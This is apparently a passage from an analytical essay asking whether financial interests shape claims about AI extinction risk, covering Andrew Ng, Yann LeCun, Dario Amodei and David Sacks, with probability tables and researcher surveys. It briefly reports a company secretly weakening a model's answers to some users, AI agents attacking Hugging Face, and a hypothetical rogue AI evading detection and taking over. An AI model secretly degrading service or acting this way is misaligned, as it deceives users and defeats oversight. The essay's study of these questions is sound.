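The private companies don't publish the size of Ng's stakes, so outsiders can't tell which interest matters most to him. AI Fund has the clearest reason to oppose strict rules on models. One of its startups might, for example, sell a tutoring program built on an LLM. With a closed model, the startup pays the model's owner a fee for every question a pupil asks, and the owner can raise the fee, change the terms or release a competing tutoring program. The startup could instead run an open-weight model on rented computers, where competition between rental firms keeps the price near the cost of the computing. A law that persuaded Meta to stop releasing its open-weight models would take this choice away, even if the law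 placed no duties on the startup.

In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng (2026) described how Anthropic restricted the use of its new model, Claude Fable 5, for building competing LLMs. At first it secretly weakened the model's answers to people it detected doing such work. The US government then imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone in June 2026. Ng wrote that developers were now wondering whether they could safely build on any one company's closed model. He has a financial reason to make this argument, but so does every developer who lost access that month, and the facts he relied on were public.

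The course companies need people to want to work with AI. In his Halloween letter of 2023, Ng wrote that high school students had become apprehensive about the field because they had heard it might lead to extinction. The students were taking courses designed by Kira Learning, which he identified as "an AI Fund portfolio company". If such fears put students off AI, a business he had invested in could therefore lose customers. That December, he also told the US Senate about discouraged students, but didn't mention Kira Learning.

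However, a business that sells courses can also gain from some fears, because people who think AI will take their jobs have a good reason to sign up for a course about AI.

### Who has made the charge

Published accusations that Ng's investments bias him are rare, certainly rarer than those against LeCun. During the debate over California's Senate Bill 1047, Lovely's *Lies and deception* criticized another Stanford professor, Fei-Fei Li, for attacking the bill without disclosing that her company had funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against it. No similar charge against Ng seems to have attracted much notice. This may be because he is less prominent than Meta's chief scientist, and he is also open about what he owns. DeepLearning.AI publishes his newsletter, and AI Fund posted his Senate testimony on its website within a week.

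The argument from Ng's investments is still worth testing because he makes the same kind of argument about other people. He wrote in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch the year after the Halloween letter, that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors. By the same reasoning, Ng's own investors are relevant to his reassurances.

### His statements since 2015

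Ng made his best-known remark on the subject while he was at Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Siegel (2015) reposted on the site Robohub that February, a reporter asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Ng replied that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said it might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could work on it productively now, and he worried more about jobs.

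Ng used the comparison again in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). In March 2017, shortly before he left Baidu, he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the more serious problem of lost jobs. So years before anyone proposed licensing large models, he already suspected that the fear was useful to somebody.

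Ng's tone in 2023 depended on whom he was answering. When Hinton left Google that May, *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, an article in Ng's newsletter, called Hinton's thoughts on AI risk "exceptionally well informed". The article did not mention extinction, though it listed Hinton's worry that automated code generators might eventually write programs that put people at risk. A few weeks later, Ng responded to the one-sentence extinction statement by saying that he didn't get it and saw no "meaningful risk", according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*. By the autumn he was accusing lobbyists of exploiting the fear.

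Ng (2026) still distinguished sincere critics of AI from others in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, published that March. He wrote that he respected the intellectual honesty of people who were really worried about extinction, though he deeply disagreed with them. He objected to an "anti-AI coalition" that, he said, kept looking for new arguments to slow AI down. He cited a large study in which a UK group tested messages on the public and found that warnings about extinction mostly failed to alarm people, while warnings about war and the environment worked better.

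Ng told Bloomberg TV in September 2026 that the warnings were science fiction and that the industry was stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation, as Constantin of The Next Web reported. The latest wave of warnings had begun when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Ng saw this wave as a campaign, but The Next Web had looked into it and found people imitating one another.

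### What the same view in different jobs can show

Baidu's interests might explain what Ng said in 2015, and AI Fund's need for open-weight models might explain what he said in 2023, but neither explains both. He left Baidu nine years ago, and in 2015 AI Fund did not exist and hardly anyone was debating open-weight models. It is simpler to suppose that he has believed the same thing throughout than that a different company shaped his view in each period.

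This doesn't rule out an influence that all his jobs had in common. Every main job Ng has had since 2011 has involved building AI or teaching people to use it, and he already had his stake in Coursera when he first made his remark about Mars. If he concluded that AI might kill everyone, he would have to think badly of much of his life's work, whoever was paying him.

Selection could produce the same pattern. In 2016 Ng recalled hoping, as a high school student, that AI would do people's work so that they could spend more time with those they loved. A teenager with that hope is more likely than most to go into AI and to think well of it afterwards. His optimism would then have led to his career rather than resulted from it. The only evidence for this is his own recollection, which he gave while working for Baidu.

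Such a career doesn't determine what a person will think. Hinton and Bengio had spent longer than Ng building and teaching neural networks, and both became alarmed in 2023. If Ng's career biased him, it made him slower to worry than he would otherwise have been, and we can't tell from his own statements how much slower.

Ng argued in both 2015 and 2023 that AI was not an existential danger, but he gave different reasons. In 2015 he said AI was too far from human intelligence to be a danger. He gave the example of systems that translated English into Chinese. They had read far more of both languages than any person could in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had read a tiny fraction as much. He concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". In December 2023 he told the Senate that AI was safe partly because advanced systems were "already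 smart enough to know" that people want them to obey the law and do no harm.

We would expect this of motivated reasoning, in which a person who loses one argument finds another for the same conclusion. But the two arguments don't contradict each other, since a system can be harmless at both stages for different reasons. Ng could also fairly say that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's LLMs, was one of the new ideas he had said were needed. And he has taken some account of the progress. In 2015 he thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if ever. By 2026 he expected AI with general human abilities to take decades, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. These are different events, so the dates can't be compared exactly, but decades is soon enough that his comparison to "overpopulation on Mars" no longer seems a good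 one.

### His reasons for doubting extinction

Ng gave his fullest case in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. His main objection, as in the Halloween letter, was that nobody had shown him a plausible path to extinction. He also drew on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how people judge risks. People asked about a tsunami picture one and then overestimate its likelihood, and Ng thought AI scientists might be making the same mistake. That could explain why people overestimate a small risk, but it can't show that the risk is small.

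He also proposed a better method of listing the steps that lead to a catastrophe, estimating the chance of each and multiplying those chances together. He then tried it for an AI takeover within the next 100 years. The second column of figures below uses different, invented numbers for two of the steps.

| Step | Ng's estimate (each "less than") | If one failure makes the next likelier |
|---|---|---|
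| A top AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems don't notice it or act to stop it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 |

Constantin reported the one-in-10-million figure as Ng's estimate of the odds of extinction. But Ng had called the calculation a hypothetical example of the method, with "debatable assumptions", although he also said he believed the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small".

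A reader can check most of this without knowing anything about AI Fund. The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. A system clever enough to go wrong undetected in one laboratory might well escape detection elsewhere, and other leading systems might share its fault because companies train them in similar ways. With the invented numbers, which account for this, the risk is 500 times as high, even though the first step is no more likely. The calculation also leaves out other routes to extinction, which the total risk would have to include.

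Ng labeled each of his figures "my estimate", and a reader who can't judge how often AI systems go wrong has to take the 1 in 1,000 on trust. His interests could make a difference here, because someone who wants a small answer can make it ten times smaller by choosing 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100, without any visible mistake in the argument.

Ng made two other arguments that don't depend much on trust. He thought biological weapons would remain hard to make, and said most of the biologists he had asked agreed. We can't check which biologists he asked, but he also suggested an early warning that anyone can watch for. Well-funded drug companies should be producing many cheap new cures before a poor terrorist group can produce a weapon. The idea is useful, but a drug has to pass years of trials and a weapon doesn't, so the warning might come late. Thubron reported in *Google Brain co-founder tests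 AI doomsday threat* that, after the Senate forum, Ng also tried to persuade ChatGPT to "kill us all" and failed. Anyone could have repeated the test. It was a fair answer to the idea that a 2023 chatbot might do something terrible by misunderstanding a request, but we can't learn much from it about the more independent agents that came later.

### Where his money matters more

The value of Ng's investments depends much more directly on regulation than on the true chance of extinction. AI Fund's startups could still prosper for years if that chance were 10 percent, but a law that ended the supply of open-weight models would affect them within months. His investments are therefore a stronger reason to doubt his claims about what governments should do than his claims about whether AI will kill everyone, though he often makes the two together.

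To explain why governments should regulate applications of AI and not the technology, he told the Senate that a 100-horsepower electric motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but that either could go into a dangerous medical device or a weapon, so it makes sense to regulate the device and the weapon. He thought rules based on the size of an AI model made the same mistake as rules based on horsepower. In November 2023 he took a similar message to two international meetings in San Francisco, telling governments not to stifle open source, as he wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!*

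California's bill SB 1047 applied to models based on their size and cost, so it was natural for Ng to oppose it, and Fortune (2024) listed him among its critics. The bill would not have regulated his startups because it exempted small companies, as Brookings pointed out. His financial interest was in what the large developers would do next, especially whether Meta would keep giving its models away. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, as Astral Codex Ten noted, although Ng had been accusing large companies of wanting rules of this kind.

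Ng's policy on regulation would suit his newer investments but could inconvenience his oldest, Coursera. He wants governments to regulate applications, which AI Fund and Landing AI make, and to leave alone the large models, which other companies train. An investor in applications who only wanted to avoid rules would surely recommend the reverse. But Ng also wants the rules to become stricter as an application reaches more people, so that a startup with 100 users has little to do and a company with 100 million has a lot. Most of AI Fund's startups would then avoid the heavy requirements until they had succeeded. Coursera might not, since it has more than 100 million registered learners and Ng called for new transparency duties on "any company that delivers content to a large audience".

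In 2026 he was willing to accept some government involvement. Anthropic's Mythos model was very good at finding security flaws in software, and that June the White House issued an executive order in response. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) called the danger "a legitimate risk" and the order "a reasonable compromise". In 2023 he had told the Senate that better tools for finding flaws would favor defenders, except where a powerful attacker such as a foreign state faced a weak target. He still held that view, but now thought the government should help defenders while they caught up.

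This is some evidence that he will take a danger seriously once somebody demonstrates it. He gave up little, because the order only set up a voluntary arrangement for the largest laboratories to share models with the government. He still opposed making developers liable when other people misuse their models, which SB 1047 might have done. He also supported a White House proposal to stop individual states from limiting AI development. Such a law would protect the supply of models his companies build on, whether or not he is right about extinction.

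## The reverse charge: do warnings of extinction serve companies and funders?

Ng and LeCun apply the incentive explanation to the people who warn of extinction. Critics have made this reverse charge in three forms. Warnings may lead governments to write rules that large companies can afford to follow and small ones can't, which is regulatory capture. They may advertise a product by making it sound immensely powerful. Or they may bring grants and jobs to people who study the danger. Each form needs its own test because a company's reasons for lobbying don't explain why a graduate student applied for a grant.

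### Who makes the charge

The investor Bill Gurley complained of regulatory capture in AI a month before LeCun and Ng did, and credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). In October 2023 LeCun told the *Financial Times* that other companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". Gizmodo's *Meta's AI guy* mocked this as a plea from Meta not to be regulated.

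In his post of 29 October, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, but he accused the worried scientists only of helping that effort. In the text that DailyAI reproduced, he told Tegmark that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research. He feared that a ban would let a few companies on the US West Coast and in China control people's "entire digital diet".

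He made the advertising charge in May 2026. "Don't listen to CEOs", he told Axios, arguing that they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful. The dispute that week was mostly about jobs, as Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, explained, and LeCun advised people to listen to economists instead. But he applied the point to extinction as well. Some researchers on AI's present harms had long objected that talk of extinction oversells the products and distracts from those harms, a charge discussed by Lovely, in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*

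Ng wrote in his Halloween letter of 2023 that nonprofits could raise money from fear. In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, which he called "super toxic". The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long counted AI among the greatest dangers.

### What the heads of companies have said

If warnings of extinction were good for technology companies in general, we would expect the heads of the largest ones to give them. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, compiled those executives' statements, and most had dismissed the danger or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human abilities. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells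 most of the chips that train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Elon Musk was the main exception. The other warnings came from the heads of specialized laboratories (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind).

The signatures on the extinction statement of May 2023 show much the same split. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The signatories included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed, but Nadella, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai did not.

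This counts against the claim that "Big Tech" invented the fear, but a narrower version of the charge is still plausible because the specialized laboratories have different interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains a model, so it would lose customers if a license requirement reduced the number of developers. The same requirement might protect OpenAI from competitors. But selection could also explain the split. People who founded companies to build superhuman AI had usually thought about it for years, and some were worried before they had a company to promote.

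Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A cynic could call this a good way to win over Musk, who shared the fear and became one of OpenAI's first backers. Altman's later statements are harder to explain as advertising. In November 2023, when OpenAI had far more to sell, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. Fear may have appealed to idealistic donors and calm to investors, but that explanation would fit almost anything he said, so his statements can't confirm it.

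The largest companies had an interest in calming fears about AI before the dispute over open models. In *Genius Makers*, his history of the field, Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. He brought several of his researchers, including LeCun. LeCun's skepticism therefore already suited his employer in 2014, which slightly weakens the argument that he held it before it was of much use to Meta.

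### What the laboratories lobbied for

Regulatory capture also requires that a company want the rules. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, the policy Ng attacked that autumn. But in the same period OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to soften parts of its AI Act.

California's SB 1047 was a better test because it was a real bill. It was hardest on open models, so a company with closed models that wanted to hurt Meta should have supported it, but OpenAI and Google opposed it, as Meta did. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

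| Leader and company | In 2023 | On SB 1047 in 2024 | In autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Signed the extinction statement | Company opposed it | Proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Signed the extinction statement | Google opposed it | Backed a slowdown and a global pact on human control |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Signed the extinction statement | Company sought changes, then gave qualified support | Proposed a law for the most advanced developers |
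| Elon Musk, xAI | Signed the letter calling for a six-month pause | Supported it | Backed Amodei's call for a slowdown |

OpenAI's record up to 2024 looks more like the tactic Baum described, in which a company voices concern to seem responsible and so avoids regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 policy experts about how companies might capture AI policy. They defined capture as any industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. The experts mostly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems the government considers. Wei and colleagues also noted that some accusations of capture seem to serve the accuser, and they cited LeCun as an example.

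By 2026 the laboratories were asking for more regulation. That June, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and export controls were no longer enough. The next month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that the people with "the most to lose from an AI slowdown" were lobbying hardest for regulation. It added that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complex certification process that startups and open-source developers would find much harder.

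### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's past warnings had led people to accuse it of hype and regulatory capture.

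At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out a law in more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and it would let the government block dangerous training or releases. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He still rejected a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

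David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, had been attacking such proposals for months. In September he said the fear was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he also suggested that week that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning had started the latest alarm. He called the November plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

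He is right about how fixed costs work. Suppose audits and risk assessments cost every developer $20 million a year. A large company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a startup with $40 million would spend half of its revenue. The large company might gain overall if the rule removed enough competitors.

Much depends on which companies the law would cover. In October, Sacks had criticized a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he granted some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but expected it eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of that size cost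 $20 million today and the price of computing halved every two years, it would cost $2.5 million in six years, and many more companies could afford one.

Congress could solve this by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper. If Anthropic fought such a change, Sacks would have much stronger evidence of capture than he has now. VandeHei and Allen mention a legitimate reason to include some smaller models: people can download them and remove most of the safeguards.

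The fixed-cost argument doesn't work for the waiting period. A startup that adapts an existing model for dentists isn't using it to develop a more powerful one, so the waiting period wouldn't affect it. Most of the burden would fall on Anthropic and its closest rivals. Anthropic might still benefit, because a company that is ahead tends to stay ahead if everyone has to wait equally long. But it would also be asking for a government veto over its own models, only months after export controls had led it to switch one off.

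Some people distrust the companies but still think AI needs rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argued that Trump was foolish to think no regulation was needed, but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. If he is right, the two companies' motives justify reading their draft laws closely but not dismissing the danger.

### Why a joint slowdown might pay

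Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei on the day his September essay appeared. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI. They argued that the rivals had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

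Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Sacks, however, was complaining about such requests. Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver to let the companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

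The lawsuit points to a motive that doesn't depend on startups. Suppose two laboratories could each spend an extra $10 billion to finish their next model sooner. If only one does, it takes $15 billion in profit from the other and ends up $5 billion ahead. If both do, neither takes profit from the other, and each is $10 billion poorer. Each does better by spending, whatever the other decides, so both spend. An agreement not to spend the money would save them $10 billion each, even if their executives had never worried about extinction.

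A call for everyone to slow down therefore does not go against a company's interest. Amodei wrote that coordination could buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slowed down alone would be acting against its commercial interest, and Sacks had in effect proposed this test in September, when he told the laboratories to slow down without asking for anything in return. He also said that product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do, was better than a system of government approval. Constantin (2026) reported his remarks in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

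Anthropic has partly met that test. It has begun working with outside evaluators who have employee-like access. Amodei wrote that the company had pushed back its releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. He says it has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. These are real sacrifices, but modest for such a company, and outsiders can't easily check their size.

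A laboratory that refused to slow down alone could still be sincere in its warnings. If its managers expected a more careless competitor to take its place, they would lose a great deal by stopping and might make nobody safer. This argument is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep going, which is a good reason to suspect motivated reasoning.

If the warnings were a scheme to get protective laws, it had not worked by the start of December. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay without new laws or real enforcement. Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that the AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability" in Washington.

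### Fear as advertising

LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that Amodei and Altman's talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Five months earlier, he had told Axios to ignore such executives because they were promoting their products. He could reconcile the two remarks by saying that the executives want to look powerful but misjudge how the public will react. In that case, the warnings don't serve the companies, even if the executives meant them to.

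LeCun's explanation of Amodei's warnings had also changed. In 2023 he accused Amodei and two other men of attempting regulatory capture. By October 2026 he was calling Amodei "completely deluded" and saying that effective altruists in the laboratories suffered from "paranoia". If Amodei is deluded, he believes his own warnings. LeCun could hold that Amodei is both frightened and calculating, but the more he attributes the warnings to delusion, the less he needs the companies' interests to explain them.

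Forlini also cited a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. It would be strange for staff to react this way if the warnings were only advertising.

There is better evidence that a reputation for caution helps a company recruit. Amodei wrote that many people had joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he thinks something similar sometimes happens with customers. He presents this as a way to make the whole industry safer, and it may be. It also means Anthropic competes for scarce engineers partly on its reputation for taking the danger seriously. Quartz read an earlier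 essay of his as partly a "positioning statement", and the essay could help establish that reputation.

Anthropic needs those engineers to believe that it can handle the danger they fear, or they would have no reason to help build the technology. Amodei says that with the right choices the risks can be made "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this sort of optimism more than he argues for it. If Anthropic's interests have distorted Amodei's beliefs, I doubt that the distortion is mainly in his warning.

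 His confidence that people can manage the danger is a likelier candidate, because the company could hardly exist without it.

### Grants and careers

In his remarks about effective altruism, LeCun cited a verifiable family tie between Anthropic and a charitable funder. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Forlini reported that Karnofsky also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. LeCun said that Amodei tries to distance himself from Open Philanthropy but is "totally into it". Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

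There are more financial links than LeCun mentioned. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gave the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022, the year before the center published the extinction statement. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

By 2023 Open Philanthropy was spending roughly $50 million a year on AI safety. That could pay a few hundred researchers, but it is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have put into LLMs. But a researcher who lives on one of these grants may have trouble renewing it if she concludes that the danger is negligible. The funder can also slant the debate without changing anyone's mind, by choosing applicants who already agree with it and helping them publish.

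Open Philanthropy has made some effort to seek out opposing views. In 2023 it held a contest with $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its mind about AI, and several winners argued that the danger was smaller or more distant than it supposed. The contest was a small part of its budget, but few organizations pay people to argue against their own position.

Defenders of safety researchers reply that many of these researchers gave up better-paid work. Someone who can train large models usually earns far more at a leading company than at a university or a nonprofit. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI, and Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Hinton's departure from Google is a weaker example because he was ready to retire.

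This is a good answer to the claim that such people warn of extinction for the money, but it doesn't cover everybody. A philosophy graduate with a safety grant may have had no better offer, and safety researchers who stay at Anthropic or OpenAI receive company salaries and shares. A sacrifice also doesn't prevent motivated reasoning, because a person who has given up a fortune for a cause would find it painful to conclude that the cause was a mistake.

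### The same discount for both sides

The earlier calculation for an employee who dismisses the risk also applies to a laboratory leader who warns of it. If there is a 50% chance that he would warn whatever the evidence, and he otherwise responds to it as an independent expert would, his warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, compared with 2.7 for the expert's.

If a listener who initially puts the risk at 20 percent hears LeCun dismiss it and the laboratory's leader warn of it, his new estimate depends on whose interests he takes into account.

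| Whom the listener discounts | Estimate after hearing both, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16% |
| Only LeCun | 32% |
| Only the laboratory's leader | 9% |
| Both | Just under 20% |

The two men say the same things in every row. A listener who discounts only one of them can get an answer more than three times as high as a listener who discounts only the other, and both listeners will think they have been properly skeptical of financial motives.

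The rule can produce different discounts for different people. Amodei has a far larger financial stake than a researcher on a two-year grant. It was also fairly clear in 2023 that dismissing the danger suited Meta, whereas people still dispute whether warnings help or hurt Anthropic. A listener therefore has less reason to discount Amodei's warnings heavily and some reason to discount his reassurances. The rule also applies to Gurley and Sacks, because venture capitalists invest in the startups they say regulation would harm.

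If a listener discounts everyone's claims equally to allow for their interests, he will be about as unsure as before whether LeCun or Amodei is right.

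## What comparing researchers with and without corporate jobs shows

If company jobs make researchers dismiss existential risk, researchers without such jobs should dismiss it less often. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. (Margaret Mitchell, who used to work at Google, is a different person.) LeCun was the only one of the four with a job at a large technology company. Melanie Mitchell, who had reached the same conclusion as him, is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a nonprofit research center.

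### Worried and unworried researchers in both kinds of job

The only combination missing from that stage was a worried researcher with a company job. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, fit that description, since they signed the extinction statement of May 2023 while working for Google.

Academics and people at AI companies appear on both sides of the debate. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, as Bengio did. Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who helped invent the transformer as a 20-year-old intern at Google, said in 2023 that talk of models launching "some sort of extinction-level event" was not productive, Fortune reported. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist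 at Princeton, treated a catastrophe caused by rogue AI as a speculative risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay with Sayash Kapoor.

| | Worried about existential risk | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| **Company job** | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, Google DeepMind (signed the extinction statement) | Yann LeCun, Meta until the end of 2025 (argued against the threat in Toronto); Aidan Gomez, Cohere (interview in Fortune) |
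| **University or research institute** | Yoshua Bengio, Montreal, and Stuart Russell, Berkeley (signed the pause letter) | Melanie Mitchell, Santa Fe Institute (argued against the threat in Toronto); Arvind Narayanan, Princeton (*AI as Normal Technology*) |

A company job is neither necessary nor sufficient for skepticism about existential risk. Mitchell and Narayanan are skeptical without one, while Hassabis and Legg are worried despite having one. Anyone who attributes LeCun's skepticism to his pay from a technology company has to explain why Hassabis is worried even though Google paid him.

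A company job could still make skepticism more likely. Suppose 600 of 1,000 company researchers dismissed the risk, compared with 400 of 1,000 academics. That would be a large effect, but each of the table's four cells would still represent at least 400 people, and anyone could pick two famous names from each. The table would look the same if the numbers were 500 and 500. The table is evidence against a rule without exceptions, which few critics of LeCun would defend if pressed.

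The division between researchers with and without corporate jobs is also rough. LeCun was a professor throughout his time at Meta, and Bengio co-founded a startup, Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow agreed to buy in 2020. To find an average effect, we need many more researchers, chosen by someone who didn't know their opinions.

### What the surveys found

The largest survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), closed on 24 October 2023. The researchers invited everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part and described the survey vaguely to encourage replies from people without strong views on AI risk. Of those who received the invitation, 2,778 people, or 15 percent, responded.

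In one survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16 percent because a minority gave very high figures. The median was also 5 percent within both industry and academia.

This is the most direct evidence available on whether company researchers are less worried, and it contains no sign that they are. Grace and colleagues had promised to anonymize the results, so worried employees had little reason to hide their concern, and any difference between the groups should have come from what people believed. A second question, about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, gave a similar result. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful, with a median of 12.75 percent for an "extremely good" outcome against 10 percent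 for academics, but the median for an "extremely bad" outcome was 5 percent in both groups.

Two groups can have the same median and still differ, though. Suppose 45 of every 100 company researchers answered 1 percent and only 30 of every 100 academics did. Both medians could still be 5 percent if enough people in each group answered exactly 5. Some worried people also take jobs at AI companies to make the work safer, and their answers might offset those of colleagues whose jobs had made them complacent. And "industry" covers anyone at any company who publishes in these venues, few of whom have a post like LeCun's.

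Other differences between respondents mattered more than who employed them. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10 percent, twice the figure for those who had taken it in Europe or North America. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9 percent, and those who had thought little gave 5. Grace and colleagues warned that thinking about the subject may make people worry, or worry may make them think about it. They also reported that 71 percent of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, but another of their tables lists that group's median on the same question as 5 percent. The two figures can't both be right, so I would rely only on the extinction question here.

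The survey was funded by Open Philanthropy, which has its own interest in the subject because it takes existential risk seriously. It might like a survey that asks about extinction four times, but it has less obvious reason to want researchers in industry and academia to give the same answer.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more about the reasons for people's views but surveyed far fewer people. Field contacted about 1,090 researchers and students, and 111 took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

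| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
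| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry researchers were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but slightly less likely to say that we can always turn AI off, that AGI is too far away to worry about, or that safety work wastes time. We wouldn't expect this pattern if their employers had made them less worried about AI risk.

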